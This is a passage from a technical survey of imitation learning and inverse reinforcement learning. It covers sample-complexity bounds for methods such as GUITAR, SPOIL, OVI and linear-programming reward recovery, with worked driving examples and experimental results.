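Their algorithm needs only the expert's features, not its actions, so it could learn from a video that shows a car's movements but not the driver's controls. It needs at most on the order of W²H²/ε² expert samples, where H is 1/(1−γ) and W limits the length of the reward weight vector, and they prove that this bound is optimal. The learner must still interact with the environment, because even an endless video would show only which situations the expert reaches, not which actions lead there.

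Zhou and colleagues have the fastest rates so far, with an error that shrinks as 1/K + 1/N for K episodes and N demonstrations. Halving the error takes twice as much data instead of four times as much. They get this by penalising large rewards and movement of the policy away from a reference policy. However, they bound the error only for the penalised game. To get a guarantee for the game without penalties, the designer would have to shrink both penalties along with ε. Because the bounds contain one over the size of each penalty, the data required would go back to growing as 1/ε².

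### Policies that can improve under every reward

A self-driving car may be unable to copy a human driver, for example because it can't recognise hand gestures at a junction. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025), Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues study learners whose policy class Π doesn't contain the expert's policy. They introduce a condition on the policies, reward-agnostic policy completeness, instead of assuming that the dynamics are linear.

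The definition uses the advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is how much better an action is than the current policy's average in that state. For a current policy π and a reward r, the completeness error is

E[maxₐ A(s,a)] − max E[A(s,π′(s))],

where the states follow the expert's distribution and the maximum on the right runs over the policies π′ in Π. This is the improvement available to a learner that can pick any action in any state, minus the best improvement that Π allows. The reward-agnostic error ε_Π is the largest such difference over every π in Π and every r in the reward class. It has to cover all of them because the reward player may pick any reward in the class during training.

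Suppose the expert turns left at one junction and right at another, and the learner can't distinguish the two with its sensors. Both junctions are equally common, and the journey ends after the turn. If the reward class contains a reward of 1 for copying the expert's turn and 0 otherwise, a learner with full vision could always earn 1, but this learner earns 0.5 on average whatever it does, so the completeness error is 0.5. If every reward in the class instead assigns left turns the same value at both junctions, the error is zero because the best action is the same at both. The learner can then match the expert's return even though it still can't copy the expert's turns.

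With unlimited demonstrations, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that the average shortfall after n rounds is at most

Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(log N_R/n),

where ε is the error of the policy search. When completeness holds only approximately, the term Hε_Π remains however long the algorithm runs. With H = 100 and rewards between 0 and 1, ε_Π = 0.02 costs at most 2 out of a possible 100. The search error has to be as small as 0.0001 for H²ε to equal 1. (They mention ε = 1/H, but H²ε would then be 100, the highest possible return.) With 1,000 candidate rewards, the reward player's term falls to 1 after about 69,000 rounds.

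Adding candidate rewards to the class can raise ε_Π but cannot lower it, because ε_Π is a maximum over the class. A designer therefore has a reason to keep the class small, but the class must still contain the true reward.

Their algorithm, GUITAR, starts the learner in states from the demonstrations rather than having it explore from the starting state, and improves the policy there, working back from the last stage. This requires a simulator that can start from any state. Some condition like completeness is necessary for an efficient search, because in the worst case a learner that can't copy the expert needs about as many queries as it has policies, which may be 2^H. The number of demonstrations is less of an obstacle, since another of their algorithms, STILE, needs few, although it has to know the dynamics and compare every pair of policies.

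Starting from the expert's states can waste effort if the learner can't reach them, so GUITAR can also start from other recorded states. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route. GUITAR started from states that the best policy available to the learner would visit, and over ten random seeds it was the only interactive method that solved the maze. It also learned faster than the other methods when a time limit kept the robot from reaching the second half of the maze, and when the learner's limbs differed in length from the expert's. These tests favoured GUITAR, because a designer would rarely have data from the best available policy. They also tested the choice of starting states rather than the completeness condition.

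Completeness doesn't measure whether a learner can recover from mistakes. On a narrow cliff path, for example, one wrong step ends the journey, and practising on the states the expert visits doesn't teach the learner how to get back onto the path.

### Linear Markov games

In a Markov game, several agents act at once and the next state depends on all their actions. The demonstrations come from a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. The aim is to learn policies with a small Nash gap, which is the most that any player could gain by such a change. Matching the experts' returns does not guarantee a small gap. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who always choose rock draw every game, so their average returns are the same as in equilibrium, but either could win every game by switching to paper.

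*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each player faces a linear MDP when the others follow the expert. Behavioural cloning then needs a number of demonstrations proportional to H⁵C²d/ε², along with factors for the size of the weights. The coefficient C measures how far a player's best deviations lead into feature directions that the demonstrations don't cover. Good features can keep C small by relating unfamiliar states to familiar ones, whereas C can be infinite with a separate feature for every state and action.

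The learner can avoid C if it can ask the expert what to do in any state it reaches. In a two-player game, the expert controls one player while the learner explores with the other, rewarded only by an exploration bonus. The algorithm records the expert's answers, swaps the roles, and then trains both policies by cloning. It needs about H⁶d⁴/ε² episodes and H⁷d⁴/ε² answers, regardless of the number of states. It never estimates a reward, and it uses the features to make sure exploration covers everything an opponent might do.

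Querying the expert can also remove the need for assumptions about the dynamics in single-agent problems. OVI, which Viano and colleagues introduced in July 2026, assumes only that a known class contains the expert's Q-function. It needs about H⁵/ε⁴ answers from the expert when returns are at most 1, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the size of the class.

In a two-player game on a 3×3 grid, cloning from recordings failed to close the Nash gap with either 288 tabular features or 80 features based on relative positions. The interactive algorithm closed it with both, but faster with the relative-position features. A neural-network version played Connect Four, in which the first player can force a win. Playing first, it won 97% of games against the weakest opponent, compared with 54% for cloning. Against an approximate best response to its own play, it won 21%, while cloning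 won none.

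## Learning from recorded demonstrations alone

BRIG runs the learner's policy in every round because the payoff θ·(μ(πᴱ) − μ(π)) includes μ(π), the learner's feature expectations. A learner that has only recordings of the expert can estimate μ(πᴱ) but not μ(π), because it has no data on where its own choices lead. For example, if it takes a wrong turn, the recordings may not cover the road it ends up on.

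### What copying the expert's actions requires

Behavioural cloning doesn't need μ(π), because it only learns to predict the recorded actions. Small errors can still cause substantial losses on a long journey. A driver on a cliff path who slips with probability 0.001 at each of 100 stages, and earns nothing after slipping, loses on average about 5 of the 100 available rewards. If the chance of slipping at each stage is fixed, this loss grows roughly with the square of the number of stages.

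Interaction does not always reduce this loss. Viano and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that the apparent gap between cloning and interactive methods disappears when the learner's class of policies includes the expert's policy.

The difficulty is finding such a class. If the class contains N_Π policies and the expert is deterministic, about H² log N_Π/ε demonstrations are enough. For a driver who makes one turn at one of a million junctions, a class that allows every combination of left and right turns has a log N_Π of about 693,000, so the bound at ε = 0.1 is about 7 million demonstrations, ignoring constants. With a class of 1,000 policies, about 70 would be enough, but the class would have to include this driver's policy.

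*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-stage example in which the expert usually takes a good action that no policy in the learner's class can take. The class contains an equally good policy, but the expert takes that policy's action only once in C demonstrations on average. After N demonstrations, an offline learner's error can still be of order C log N_Π/N. If log N_Π = 10, reducing the error to 0.1 takes on the order of 100,000 demonstrations when C = 1,000, compared with 100 when C = 1.

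### Evaluating the learner on the expert's states

We can avoid assumptions about the expert's policy by looking at the learner's Q-function instead. Let Q^π and V^π be the learner's value functions under the unknown true reward. For any state and action in the recordings, the Bellman equation gives

Q^πₕ(s,a) − V^πₕ(s) = rₕ(s,a) + E[V^πₕ₊₁(s′)] − V^πₕ(s).

Now average both sides over the expert's visits and add up the stages. The rewards sum to the expert's return. Each stage's next state is the following stage's current state, so the value terms cancel, except for −V^π₁ at the starting state, which is minus the learner's return. This leaves the performance difference lemma:

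J(πᴱ) − J(π) = Σ Eᴱ[Q^πₕ(s,a) − Q^πₕ(s,π)].

Here Eᴱ averages over the expert's states and actions, and Q(s,π) is the average of Q over the learner's choice of action in s. Each term is what the learner would gain by copying the expert once and then going back to its own policy.

Every state in this formula comes from the expert, so the recordings cover it. The only unknown is Q^π, which depends on both the reward and the dynamics. If Q^π(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ^π, with one weight vector for all stages as in discounted problems, the gap is proportional to θ^π·g, where

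g = Eᴱ[φ(s,a) − φ(s,π)].

The learner can estimate g because it knows the features and its own policy. θ^π is unknown, but if its length is at most B, then θ^π·g is at most B‖g‖. The learner can therefore replace the unknown reward and dynamics with an adversary that picks the worst θ of length B.

### How SPOIL works

Moulin and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called SPOIL (saddle-point offline imitation learning). Its inputs are recorded state-action pairs, the features φ, the bound B, a step size η and a number of rounds K. It starts from a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability, and each round has three steps:

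1. Average φ(s,a) − φ(s,π) over the recordings to get an estimate ĝ.
2. Let the adversary pick the weights of length B that point in the direction of ĝ, θ = Bĝ/‖ĝ‖.
3. In every state, multiply the probability of each action by e^(ηφ(s,a)·θ), then rescale the probabilities to sum to one.

The output is the policy from a randomly chosen round.

Suppose the motorway junction has the extra feature that fixed it earlier, which is 1 for heading towards the motorway and 0 otherwise, and the expert heads for the motorway on 70% of trips. The learner starts at 50%, so ĝ is positive in that feature and the adversary rewards choosing the motorway. With B = 1 and η = 0.1, each round multiplies the learner's odds of choosing the motorway by about 1.1. After nine rounds the learner chooses it 71% of the time, which is more often than the expert, so the adversary reverses its weights. The learner then alternates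 between 69% and 71%.

Without the extra feature, both choices have the same features, so ĝ is zero whatever the learner does. SPOIL then never changes its starting policy and takes the motorway only half the time, even if the expert always takes it. Cloning with a separate probability for each choice would immediately learn to take the motorway.

SPOIL takes little computation to run because it never plans. The current policy depends only on the sum of the past θ's, so the algorithm stores just that sum, which is d numbers. Each round takes about NAd computational steps for N recorded pairs and A actions.

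### How much data SPOIL needs

Moulin and colleagues multiply returns by 1 − γ, so that they lie between 0 and 1. They prove that the expected shortfall is at most 5ε after

K = 2 log A/((1−γ)²ε²)

rounds, with about d/((1−γ)²ε²) recorded pairs, up to constants and logarithms. With 10 features, 10 actions and γ = 0.9, a shortfall of at most 0.1 takes about 1.15 million rounds and on the order of 2.5 million pairs.

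The proof splits the shortfall into the policy's regret against the adversary and the error in ĝ. The adversary moves after the policy, so its choice makes the shortfall on the recorded data at least as large as the true Q-function would. The error in ĝ is harder to bound because every policy depends on the same recordings. But d weights describe each policy, so the bound grows with d and not with the complexity of the expert's policy.

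The formal assumption is linear Qπ-realizability, but the proof uses it only for the policies that SPOIL generates. At the two forks with identical features, a driver with mixed habits has a Q-function that isn't linear. SPOIL can still learn from that driver because its policies treat the two forks alike.

With a nonlinear class of Q-functions, such as neural networks, the number of recorded pairs needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times as much. This is because the policy in round K depends on the sum of all earlier Q-functions. A sum of linear functions is still linear, but a sum of K networks is more complex than any one of them. With N recorded pairs, the error therefore scales like 1/√K + √(K/N), and balancing the two terms gives N of order 1/ε⁴. The adversary's step also has no closed-form solution and may be hard to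 compute.

### How SPOIL compares with cloning

The linear version of SPOIL is closely related to cloning the expert with softmax policies, π(a|s) ∝ e^(φ(s,a)·w). The gradient of the average log-likelihood with respect to w is ĝ, so maximizing the likelihood also drives ĝ to zero. With unlimited recordings, the learner then matches the expert's return whenever the learner's Q-function is linear in φ, even if no policy in the class resembles the expert's.

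Moulin and colleagues give an example with one state and five actions, whose features are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The reward is proportional to the feature, and the expert picks each extreme action about 47% of the time. A linear softmax policy can't favour both extremes, and the best fit to the expert picks all five actions equally often. The two policies are very different, so existing error bounds for cloning are large. But both policies have an average feature of zero, so they earn the same return. Moulin and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis of cloning could make use of this equality.

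SPOIL's advantage over cloning therefore depends on the policy class used for cloning. Moulin and colleagues tested this in a random linear MDP with 500 states, 1,000 actions and 7 features. One expert was a linear softmax policy and the other a three-layer neural network trained to resemble it. Over 10 random seeds, SPOIL did well with both experts, while cloning did much worse with the network, even though the policy class used for cloning contained that expert. The cloned policy gave the recorded actions a probability of almost 1, so it had probably memorised them. Moulin and colleagues designed this environment to be simpler than the expert's policy, and they expect cloning to do better than SPOIL when the environment is more complex than the policy.

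They also ran a neural-network version on three standard control tasks: CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander. To make the tasks harder, they kept only one in 20 steps of each demonstration, or one in 5 for LunarLander. Over 10 seeds, SPOIL did about as well as IQ-Learn, a leading offline method from 2021, and better than cloning and another method, P²IL. They compared the best policy each algorithm found, which someone with only recordings could not reliably identify.

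IQ-Learn has almost the same objective as SPOIL but optimises it in the opposite order. It first finds the best policy for each Q-function and then searches over Q-functions. Without regularisation, the best policy can change abruptly when the Q-function changes slightly, which makes this search difficult. SPOIL changes its policy gradually and finds the worst Q-function for each new policy, so the proof can bound the return of the policy SPOIL outputs.

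### Whether SPOIL recovers a reward

SPOIL does not produce a reward. The adversary's weights describe a Q-function, and converting it into a reward with the Bellman equation requires knowing the dynamics. The weights also do not estimate the expert's true Q-function. In the motorway example, they keep switching between 1 and −1, even though the driver's preferences never change.

SPOIL instead offers a policy that works for many rewards at once. The algorithm doesn't depend on the true reward, so in a linear MDP its guarantee covers every linear reward whose Q-functions satisfy the bound B. If it covers a reward, it also covers that reward's negative. The learner therefore can't do much better than the expert, and the result is the same whether the expert was seeking collisions or avoiding them.

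### Why knowing the reward is not enough

The assumption that the learner has a class of functions containing the true reward is weaker than SPOIL's. Viano and colleagues prove that this weaker assumption is not enough, even when the true reward is the only function in the class and the learner therefore knows it exactly.

In driving terms, the example has one common starting junction and X rare ones, each rare one with probability 4ε/X. At every junction, one turn leads to a destination worth 1 and the other to a destination worth 0. For each rare junction, an independent coin flip decides in advance which turn leads to the destination worth 1. The learner knows what every destination is worth but not which turn leads to it.

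At a rare junction that the learner has never started from, any rule for choosing a turn is wrong half the time on average. The probability of never having started there after n episodes is (1 − 4ε/X)ⁿ, so the average loss is at least

X · (4ε/X) · ½ · (1 − 4ε/X)ⁿ = 2ε(1 − 4ε/X)ⁿ.

Reducing this to ε takes at least X/(8ε) episodes. With ε = 0.05, that is 2,500 episodes for 1,000 rare junctions and 2.5 million for a million. The bound holds even if the learner can explore and ask the expert what to do at every stage.

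Requiring the features to fit the dynamics rules out this example unless there are very many features. The turns lead with certainty to 2X + 2 different destinations, so a linear MDP would need at least 2X + 2 features.

The result doesn't apply to single-stage problems, where Joshi and colleagues showed in 2026 that about log N_R/ε² demonstrations are enough for a class of N_R rewards. It also doesn't apply when the learner knows the dynamics, as when a language model writes a response and each new token extends the text so far.

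### What the expert's Q-function adds

A stronger assumption is that the class contains the expert's Q-function, which includes some information about the dynamics because the Q-values at a junction depend on where each turn leads. Even this assumption isn't enough for learning from recordings alone.

Suppose a driver can stay on the main road or take a side road that ends at a fork. One turn at the fork has a reward of 0 and the other has a reward of −1. The expert knows which turn is better, so the two roads are equally good for the expert, who always stays on the main road. The class contains two Q-functions, one for each possibility about which turn is better.

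Both functions give the two roads the same value. A learner that derives its policy only from these values must choose each road half the time, so in one of the two environments it loses at least ¼ on average, however many demonstrations it has. In 500 runs on this example, Viano and colleagues found that SPOIL's average loss stayed at the constant level that the theory predicts.

SPOIL's usual assumption would prevent this failure, because it would require the class to also contain the Q-function of a learner that guesses at the fork. That function gives the side road a value of −½, so the adversary could use it to penalise the learner for leaving the main road.

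Cloning solves this example from one demonstration, but Viano and colleagues also construct a version that is hard for every offline method. They copy the example to X rare starting points and vary which road leads to the fork. Any offline learner then needs more than X/(32ε) demonstrations, even though the class still contains only two Q-functions.

There is an exception when the expert is optimal and already visits the states that the learner might reach. If returns are at most 1 and no learner policy visits any state more than C times as often as the expert does, SPOIL needs on the order of C⁴H⁵/ε⁴ demonstrations, ignoring logarithms and the size of the class. In the fork example, C is infinite. Viano and colleagues don't consider this condition easy to satisfy in practice.

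### When interaction helps

A learner that can question the expert can use the performance difference lemma with the roles swapped:

J(πᴱ) − J(π) = Σ E^π[Qᴱₕ(s,πᴱ) − Qᴱₕ(s,π)].

The states now come from the learner and the Q-function is the expert's, so the class only has to contain that one Q-function. However, the learner must find out what the expert would do in the states the learner reaches. At the fork, it only needs to ask the expert one question.

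OVI, their interactive algorithm, works through the stages in order because the learner's earlier choices determine which states it reaches later. At each stage, it collects states by running the policy learned so far, asks the expert for an action in each state, and plays SPOIL's game on the answers. It then fixes the policy for that stage.

A variant called OVI+ reduces the number of questions from about H⁵/ε⁴ to H³/ε² by reusing the expert's answers. At H = 10 and ε = 0.1, it asks 10,000 times fewer questions, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of episodes still grows as 1/ε⁴.

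The expert's Q-function can be far simpler than its policy. In one example, a robot sees an n-bit image and has two equally good actions, and the expert uses a complicated rule to choose between them based on the image. A policy class that covers every such expert must have a log-size of at least 2ⁿ − n − 1 bits, which is over a million for n = 20. A two-dimensional class of Q-functions covers all these experts, because the rule doesn't affect the values. But the task is easy, since always choosing the same action is optimal.

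Viano and colleagues also tested limited policy classes on four control tasks. The experts were networks with two layers of 64 neurons, and the learners had between 2 and 64 neurons per layer. The researchers compared OVI with SPOIL, cloning and DAgger, an interactive form of cloning that trains on the expert's answers in states the learner visits. Each method had 10 demonstrations or 10 rounds of questions to the expert, and the results were averages over 50 seeds.

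With 64 neurons, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks. They got worse as the networks shrank, while OVI did well even with 2 neurons per layer. SPOIL generally declined faster than OVI, which fits SPOIL's stronger assumption. But a small network may also be harder to train, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of what the network can represent.

The table compares the assumptions, with H in place of 1/(1−γ), ordinary unscaled returns, and logarithmic factors omitted.

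| What the learner can represent | Recordings only | With interaction |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | Enough with one stage or known dynamics; otherwise the cost can grow with the number of states | The cost can still grow with the number of states |
| The expert's policy | Cloning: H² log N_Π/ε² demonstrations | DAgger, with questions to the expert |
| The expert's Q-function | Cost can grow with the number of states, unless an optimal expert covers the learner's states | OVI, with questions to the expert |
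| Every policy's Q-function, linear in φ | SPOIL: H⁴d/ε² demonstrations | A version of OVI that mixes expert and learner states |
| Reward and transitions, linear in φ | SPOIL: H⁴d/ε² demonstrations | BRIG, with no questions to the expert |

Abbeel and Ng's bound is smaller than SPOIL's by a factor of H², or 100 at H = 10, but their method needs known dynamics and a linear reward.

SPOIL's bound is lower than cloning's only if log N_Π is greater than H²d. With H = 10 and d = 10, the threshold is 1,000. Log N_Π is far above that for a policy class that allows any combination of turns at a million junctions, and far below it for a class of a few thousand policies.

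## Linear programs that search for the reward directly

SPOIL needs no planning, but it returns a policy and no reward. Linear programming can find a reward without planning for each candidate, because it solves for the reward and a value function together. A linear program minimises or maximises a weighted sum of its unknowns subject to linear inequalities, and good solvers take time polynomial in the size of the program.

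### Optimality as a list of inequalities

In a discounted problem, take any reward r and any function V of the state, and define the slack of each state and action as

g(s,a) = V(s) − r(s,a) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

If the slack is never negative, V(s) is at least the return any policy can earn from s. If the slack is also zero for every choice the expert makes, V at the starting state equals the expert's return, so no policy can beat the expert and r is feasible. Conversely, every feasible reward passes this test when V is its optimal value function. Both conditions are linear in r and V together.

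Suppose a driver is on a back road or a motorway, and can stay or switch at each step. The expert starts on the back road, switches to the motorway and stays there. Let γ = ½, and let b and m be the rewards for a step on the back road and the motorway. Zero slack for the expert's choices gives

V(motorway) = m + ½V(motorway) = 2m and V(back road) = b + ½V(motorway) = b + m.

The slack for staying on the back road is (b + m) − b − ½(b + m) = (m − b)/2. For leaving the motorway it is 2m − m − ½(b + m), which is also (m − b)/2. The reward therefore explains the driver exactly when m ≥ b.

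The zero reward passes, and so does any reward that is the same on both roads. To exclude them, we can require the slacks to sum to 1, which gives m − b = 1. The remaining solutions, such as (0, 1) and (5, 6), differ only by a constant and rank all policies the same way.

With finitely many states, we can solve for V in terms of the reward, as Ng and Russell did, so that only inequalities in the reward remain. Komanduru and Honorio write each inequality as a bound on the dot product of the reward and a vector computed from the dynamics. They require every product to be at least 1 and, among the rewards that satisfy this, pick the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. Here both vectors are (−1, 1), and their product with (b, m) is m − b.

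Keeping the sum of absolute rewards small limits the effect of errors in the estimated dynamics. If every entry of the vectors is within 0.01 of its true value and the sum is 40, each product is off by at most 0.4. Each product is therefore still at least 0.6 in the true environment, so the expert is optimal there. A designer can check this after solving the program, without knowing the gap β in advance.

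In tests on 30 random environments with five states and five actions, this program almost always found a correct reward once it had the number of samples the theory requires. Ng and Russell's original program did much worse. But γ was only 0.1, so rewards more than a step or two ahead hardly mattered.

### What changes in continuous spaces

If the state is a speed or a position, r and V are functions of a continuous variable, so the program has infinitely many unknowns. It also has infinitely many inequalities, one for each state and action.

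Features reduce the unknowns to a set of weights if r is written as a weighted sum of one list of known functions and V as a weighted sum of another. The true reward or its value function may not be expressible this way. There are also still infinitely many inequalities, so the designer has to impose them only at selected points, and the program can then return a reward that violates them between those points.

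A linear MDP does not necessarily provide features for V. Its Q-functions are linear in φ(s,a), but V is the maximum of Q over actions, and a maximum of linear functions is usually not linear. If the designer knows the expert's policy and that policy is optimal in every state, the d functions φᵢ(s,πᴱ(s)) can serve as the features for V.

### One set of functions for rewards and transitions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, by Dexter, Bello and Honorio, represents the reward and the dynamics with the same functions. The state is a number between −1 and 1, there are finitely many actions, and the reward depends only on the state. The learner knows the expert's policy and can simulate a step from any state.

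The functions φ₁, φ₂, … are orthonormal: the integral of φᵢφⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Legendre polynomials are one example. The reward and the transition density for each action are

r(s) = Σ αᵢφᵢ(s) and pₐ(s′|s) = Σ φᵢ(s′)Zᵢⱼφⱼ(s).

By orthonormality, the expected reward one step ahead is αᵀZφ(s), so the step only multiplies the coefficients by the matrix Z.

For instance, let s be a car's position in its lane and let p(s′|s) = ½(1 + ss′). If the reward is s, the expected reward one step later is s/3, and two steps later it is s/9. If the expansion for every action stopped after k terms, the environment would be a linear MDP with k features per action. In general it does not stop, so the algorithm truncates it:

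1. For each action, draw n states at random, simulate one step from each, and average 2φᵢ(s′)φⱼ(s) to estimate Zᵢⱼ for i and j up to k.
2. Use these estimates to write the advantage of the expert's action over each alternative as a linear function of α.
3. Choose a grid that has a point within distance c of every state, and require this advantage to be at least 1 at every grid point.
4. Solve a linear program for the α with the smallest sum of absolute values.

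Dexter and colleagues prove that the result is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The main conditions include that some reward whose absolute coefficients sum to 1 gives the expert's action an advantage of at least β in every state, and that this advantage changes at a rate of at most ρ, with cρ < β, so that it stays positive between grid points.

The third condition concerns how fast the coefficients decay. The absolute values in each row of Z must sum to at most some Δ < 1/(2γ), and the part of each row that truncation removes must sum to at most (β − cρ)(½ − γΔ)²/8. The number of samples per action is then

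n = 512 k² log(2k²|A|/δ) / ((β − cρ)²(½ − γΔ)⁴),

where |A| is the number of actions. The linear program has k unknowns and on the order of k|A|/c constraints. With k = 10, three actions, β − cρ = 0.1, γ = 0.25, Δ = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 12 billion samples per action, although the program itself is tiny.

With an orthonormal basis that includes the constant function, the limit on Δ can be met only if γ < ½. The coefficient that multiplies the constant function in both s and s′ is 1 in every environment, as in the lane example, because probabilities integrate to 1, so Δ is at least 1. Leaving the constant function out of the repeated steps should avoid this restriction, since a constant reward never affects which action is best.

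For trigonometric functions, Dexter and colleagues derive the decay from smoothness by bounding the transition density's sixth-order mixed derivative, taken three times in each state. The number of terms k then grows only as one over the square root of the allowed truncation error. Under a tighter limit on Δ, the number of samples grows roughly as 1/β³, so halving β requires about eight times as many samples.

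Their experiments used random polynomial transitions. In the main test, with three actions and β of about 0.04, the chance of failure fell exponentially with n/k², as the bound predicts. The test used γ = 0.7 and Δ = 1.45, but the theorem would require Δ < 0.71. This suggests the method works beyond the conditions under which they proved it correct.

The computation grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A grid with 100 points per dimension has a million points in three dimensions and a trillion in six, and the number of basis functions grows in the same way. When the state splits into small parts that evolve independently, Dexter and colleagues avoid this growth by solving each part separately and adding up the rewards. But the expert's action then has to be optimal for each part on its own, which rules out a driver who gives up some speed for a safer position.

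### Sampling the inequalities

In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) allow both states and actions to be continuous and do not expand the transitions. They assume that the state and action spaces are bounded, and that the reward and the next-state distribution change gradually with the state and action. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

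Their program relaxes the two optimality conditions by an amount ε. The slack must be at least −ε everywhere, and its discounted total along the expert's trajectories must be at most ε on average. Raising V everywhere by ε/(1−γ) removes the negative slack, so the expert's shortfall is at most

ε + ε/(1−γ) = ε(2−γ)/(1−γ).

At γ = 0.9 this is 11ε, and at γ = 0.99 it is 101ε. The program finds the reward and value weights that minimize ε, with the absolute sum of each set capped at θ.

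To rule out trivial solutions, they require the slack to integrate to 1 over all states and actions. They prove that this excludes every constant cost, but the proof works only if the starting states cover the whole state space. Otherwise, V could create the required slack in a region that no policy reaches.

If the features can express the true reward and its optimal value function within the cap, the smallest ε is zero. Otherwise, it is at most a constant times the sum of the two approximation errors, which include errors in the functions' slopes as well as their values. At γ = 0.9, with features no larger than 1 and one dimension each for state and action, the constant is at least 2,300, so a total error of 0.001 adds at least 2.3 to the bound on ε. But the features only have to fit one reward and its value function, not every linear reward at once as in a linear MDP.

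The program still has infinitely many inequalities, so Kamoutsi and colleagues impose them at N randomly chosen state-action pairs. A general theorem about such sampled programs says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the solution violates at most a fraction η of all the inequalities if

N ≥ (2/η) log(1/δ) + 2q + (2q/η) log(2/η),

where q is the number of unknowns. With 13 unknowns, η = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 14,400 pairs are enough, whatever the dimension.

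But even if only a small fraction of the constraints are violated, one violation can still be large. To rule this out, they assume that the slack changes gradually. If it changes at a rate of at most L, a violation of size ε at one point implies violations throughout a surrounding ball of radius ε/L. The ball's volume is of order (ε/L)^D, where D is the combined dimension of states and actions, so η must be smaller than that. With ε/L = 0.01 and the same 13 unknowns, N is about 2.6 million for D = 2 and 7 × 10¹⁴ for D = 6, ignoring constants in the volume.

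The number of demonstrations doesn't grow this way. When the learner has only recordings and a simulator, it needs on the order of θ²n_c log(n_c/δ)/((1−γ)²ε²) demonstrations, where n_c is the number of reward features. It also has to simulate many next states for each sampled pair. The constants are again large. For nine features no larger than 1, with θ = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 520 million demonstrations.

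Kamoutsi and colleagues tested the method on a one-dimensional control problem with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, nine cost features and three value features. In 1,000 runs, it needed far fewer samples than the theory requires. As N grew, the expert's cost approached the lowest achievable cost under the learned cost function. Replacing the known dynamics with simulated transitions greatly increased the number of pairs needed. The features could express the true cost exactly, so the experiment does not show how well the method works when they cannot.

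Polynomial features are useful when sensors record the expert's states and actions inaccurately. If a position sensor adds independent noise with mean zero and variance 0.04, the average squared position is 0.04 too high. If the variance is known, the learner can subtract it. In *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems under noisy observations*, Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026) combine such corrections with the known dynamics and then solve a convex program. They prove that the estimate converges to a correct answer as the data and the number of polynomials grow.

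### Programs for a fixed set of recordings

*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a linear program for finite environments that uses neither a simulator nor exploration. Each inequality is multiplied by how often the recorded expert visits the corresponding state and action, so transitions that the data do not cover drop out. Small tolerances allow for sampling error.

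With high probability, the expert does nearly as well under the resulting reward as any policy that visits no state-action pair more than B times as often as the expert. For N recordings of H stages, and returns multiplied by 1 − γ, the error is of order

B√(SA/N) + (1 + B)γ^H,

plus the tolerance that the designer chooses. The second term comes from cutting the recordings short. At γ = 0.95 and B = 10, it takes recordings of about 137 stages to reduce this term to 0.01.

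The comparison with other policies is informative only where the expert's behaviour varies. Suppose the expert always turns left. The program sets the reward for turning right to zero because the data contain no right turns, and may then assign −1 to turning left. Under that reward, the expert should have turned right. No finite B covers a policy that turns right, so the guarantee doesn't exclude this outcome.

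The linear program picks a useful reward from the set by maximising the difference between the expert's return and that of a policy that acts at random. This also favours a positive reward for the left turn. Human judgements about which of two trajectories is better enter the program as further linear inequalities.

In environments with 10 states and two actions, the experiments measured how far optimal behaviour under the learned reward was from optimal behaviour under the true one. Over 200 runs per sample size, the linear programs generally had smaller errors than a method that fits a probabilistic model of the expert. Adding comparisons between trajectories reduced the errors further. The theory doesn't explain this accuracy, because the recordings had only 20 stages at γ = 0.95, where the truncation term alone is at least 0.7.

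### Several imperfect demonstrators

The program that Kim and colleagues proposed in May 2026 for imperfect demonstrators has the same structure. It uses one value function for all demonstrators, so each new demonstrator adds a single inequality, which limits the gap between V at the start and that demonstrator's return. Adding demonstrators can shrink the set of acceptable rewards but never enlarge it, and the true reward stays in the set if the stated limits on the demonstrators' shortfalls are correct.

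Demonstrators can be informative even if none of them is close to optimal. Suppose two drivers each know one of two shortcuts, each shortcut raises the reward by 0.1, and each driver's shortfall from the optimum is limited to 0.1. If a candidate reward has the first shortcut lower the reward by 0.05 and the second still raise it by 0.1, the first driver's shortfall is 0.15, so the program rejects the candidate. If the second shortcut raised the reward by only 0.05, the shortfall would be exactly 0.1 and the program would accept the candidate. Because covering both shortcuts doesn't guarantee that a wrong reward is rejected, the recovery theorem also requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit is tight enough to exclude it.

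They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use just one portal. In the other test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. The table gives the optimal policy's average shortfall under the learned reward, over 20 random maps. The comparison method, maximum entropy IRL, assumes that demonstrators choose better behaviour more often.

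| Demonstrators | Linear program | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, knows one portal | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| 20, each knows a different portal | 0.043 | 0.550 |
| 20, each knows one more than the last | 0.002 | 0.330 |

A neural-network version trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to score answers to arithmetic tasks with five tools. Each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. With one demonstrator, the model scored the correct answer above an answer with at most one error in 64% of cases, and with five demonstrators it did so in 75%. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing. This version replaces the inequalities with penalties and searches over network weights, so neither the polynomial running time nor the recovery theorem applies to it.

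### What is polynomial and what a designer can check

All of these linear programs can be solved in time polynomial in their size. The difficulty is how large the program and the dataset have to be.

| Program | Main unknowns | Growth in data or constraints |
|---|---|---|
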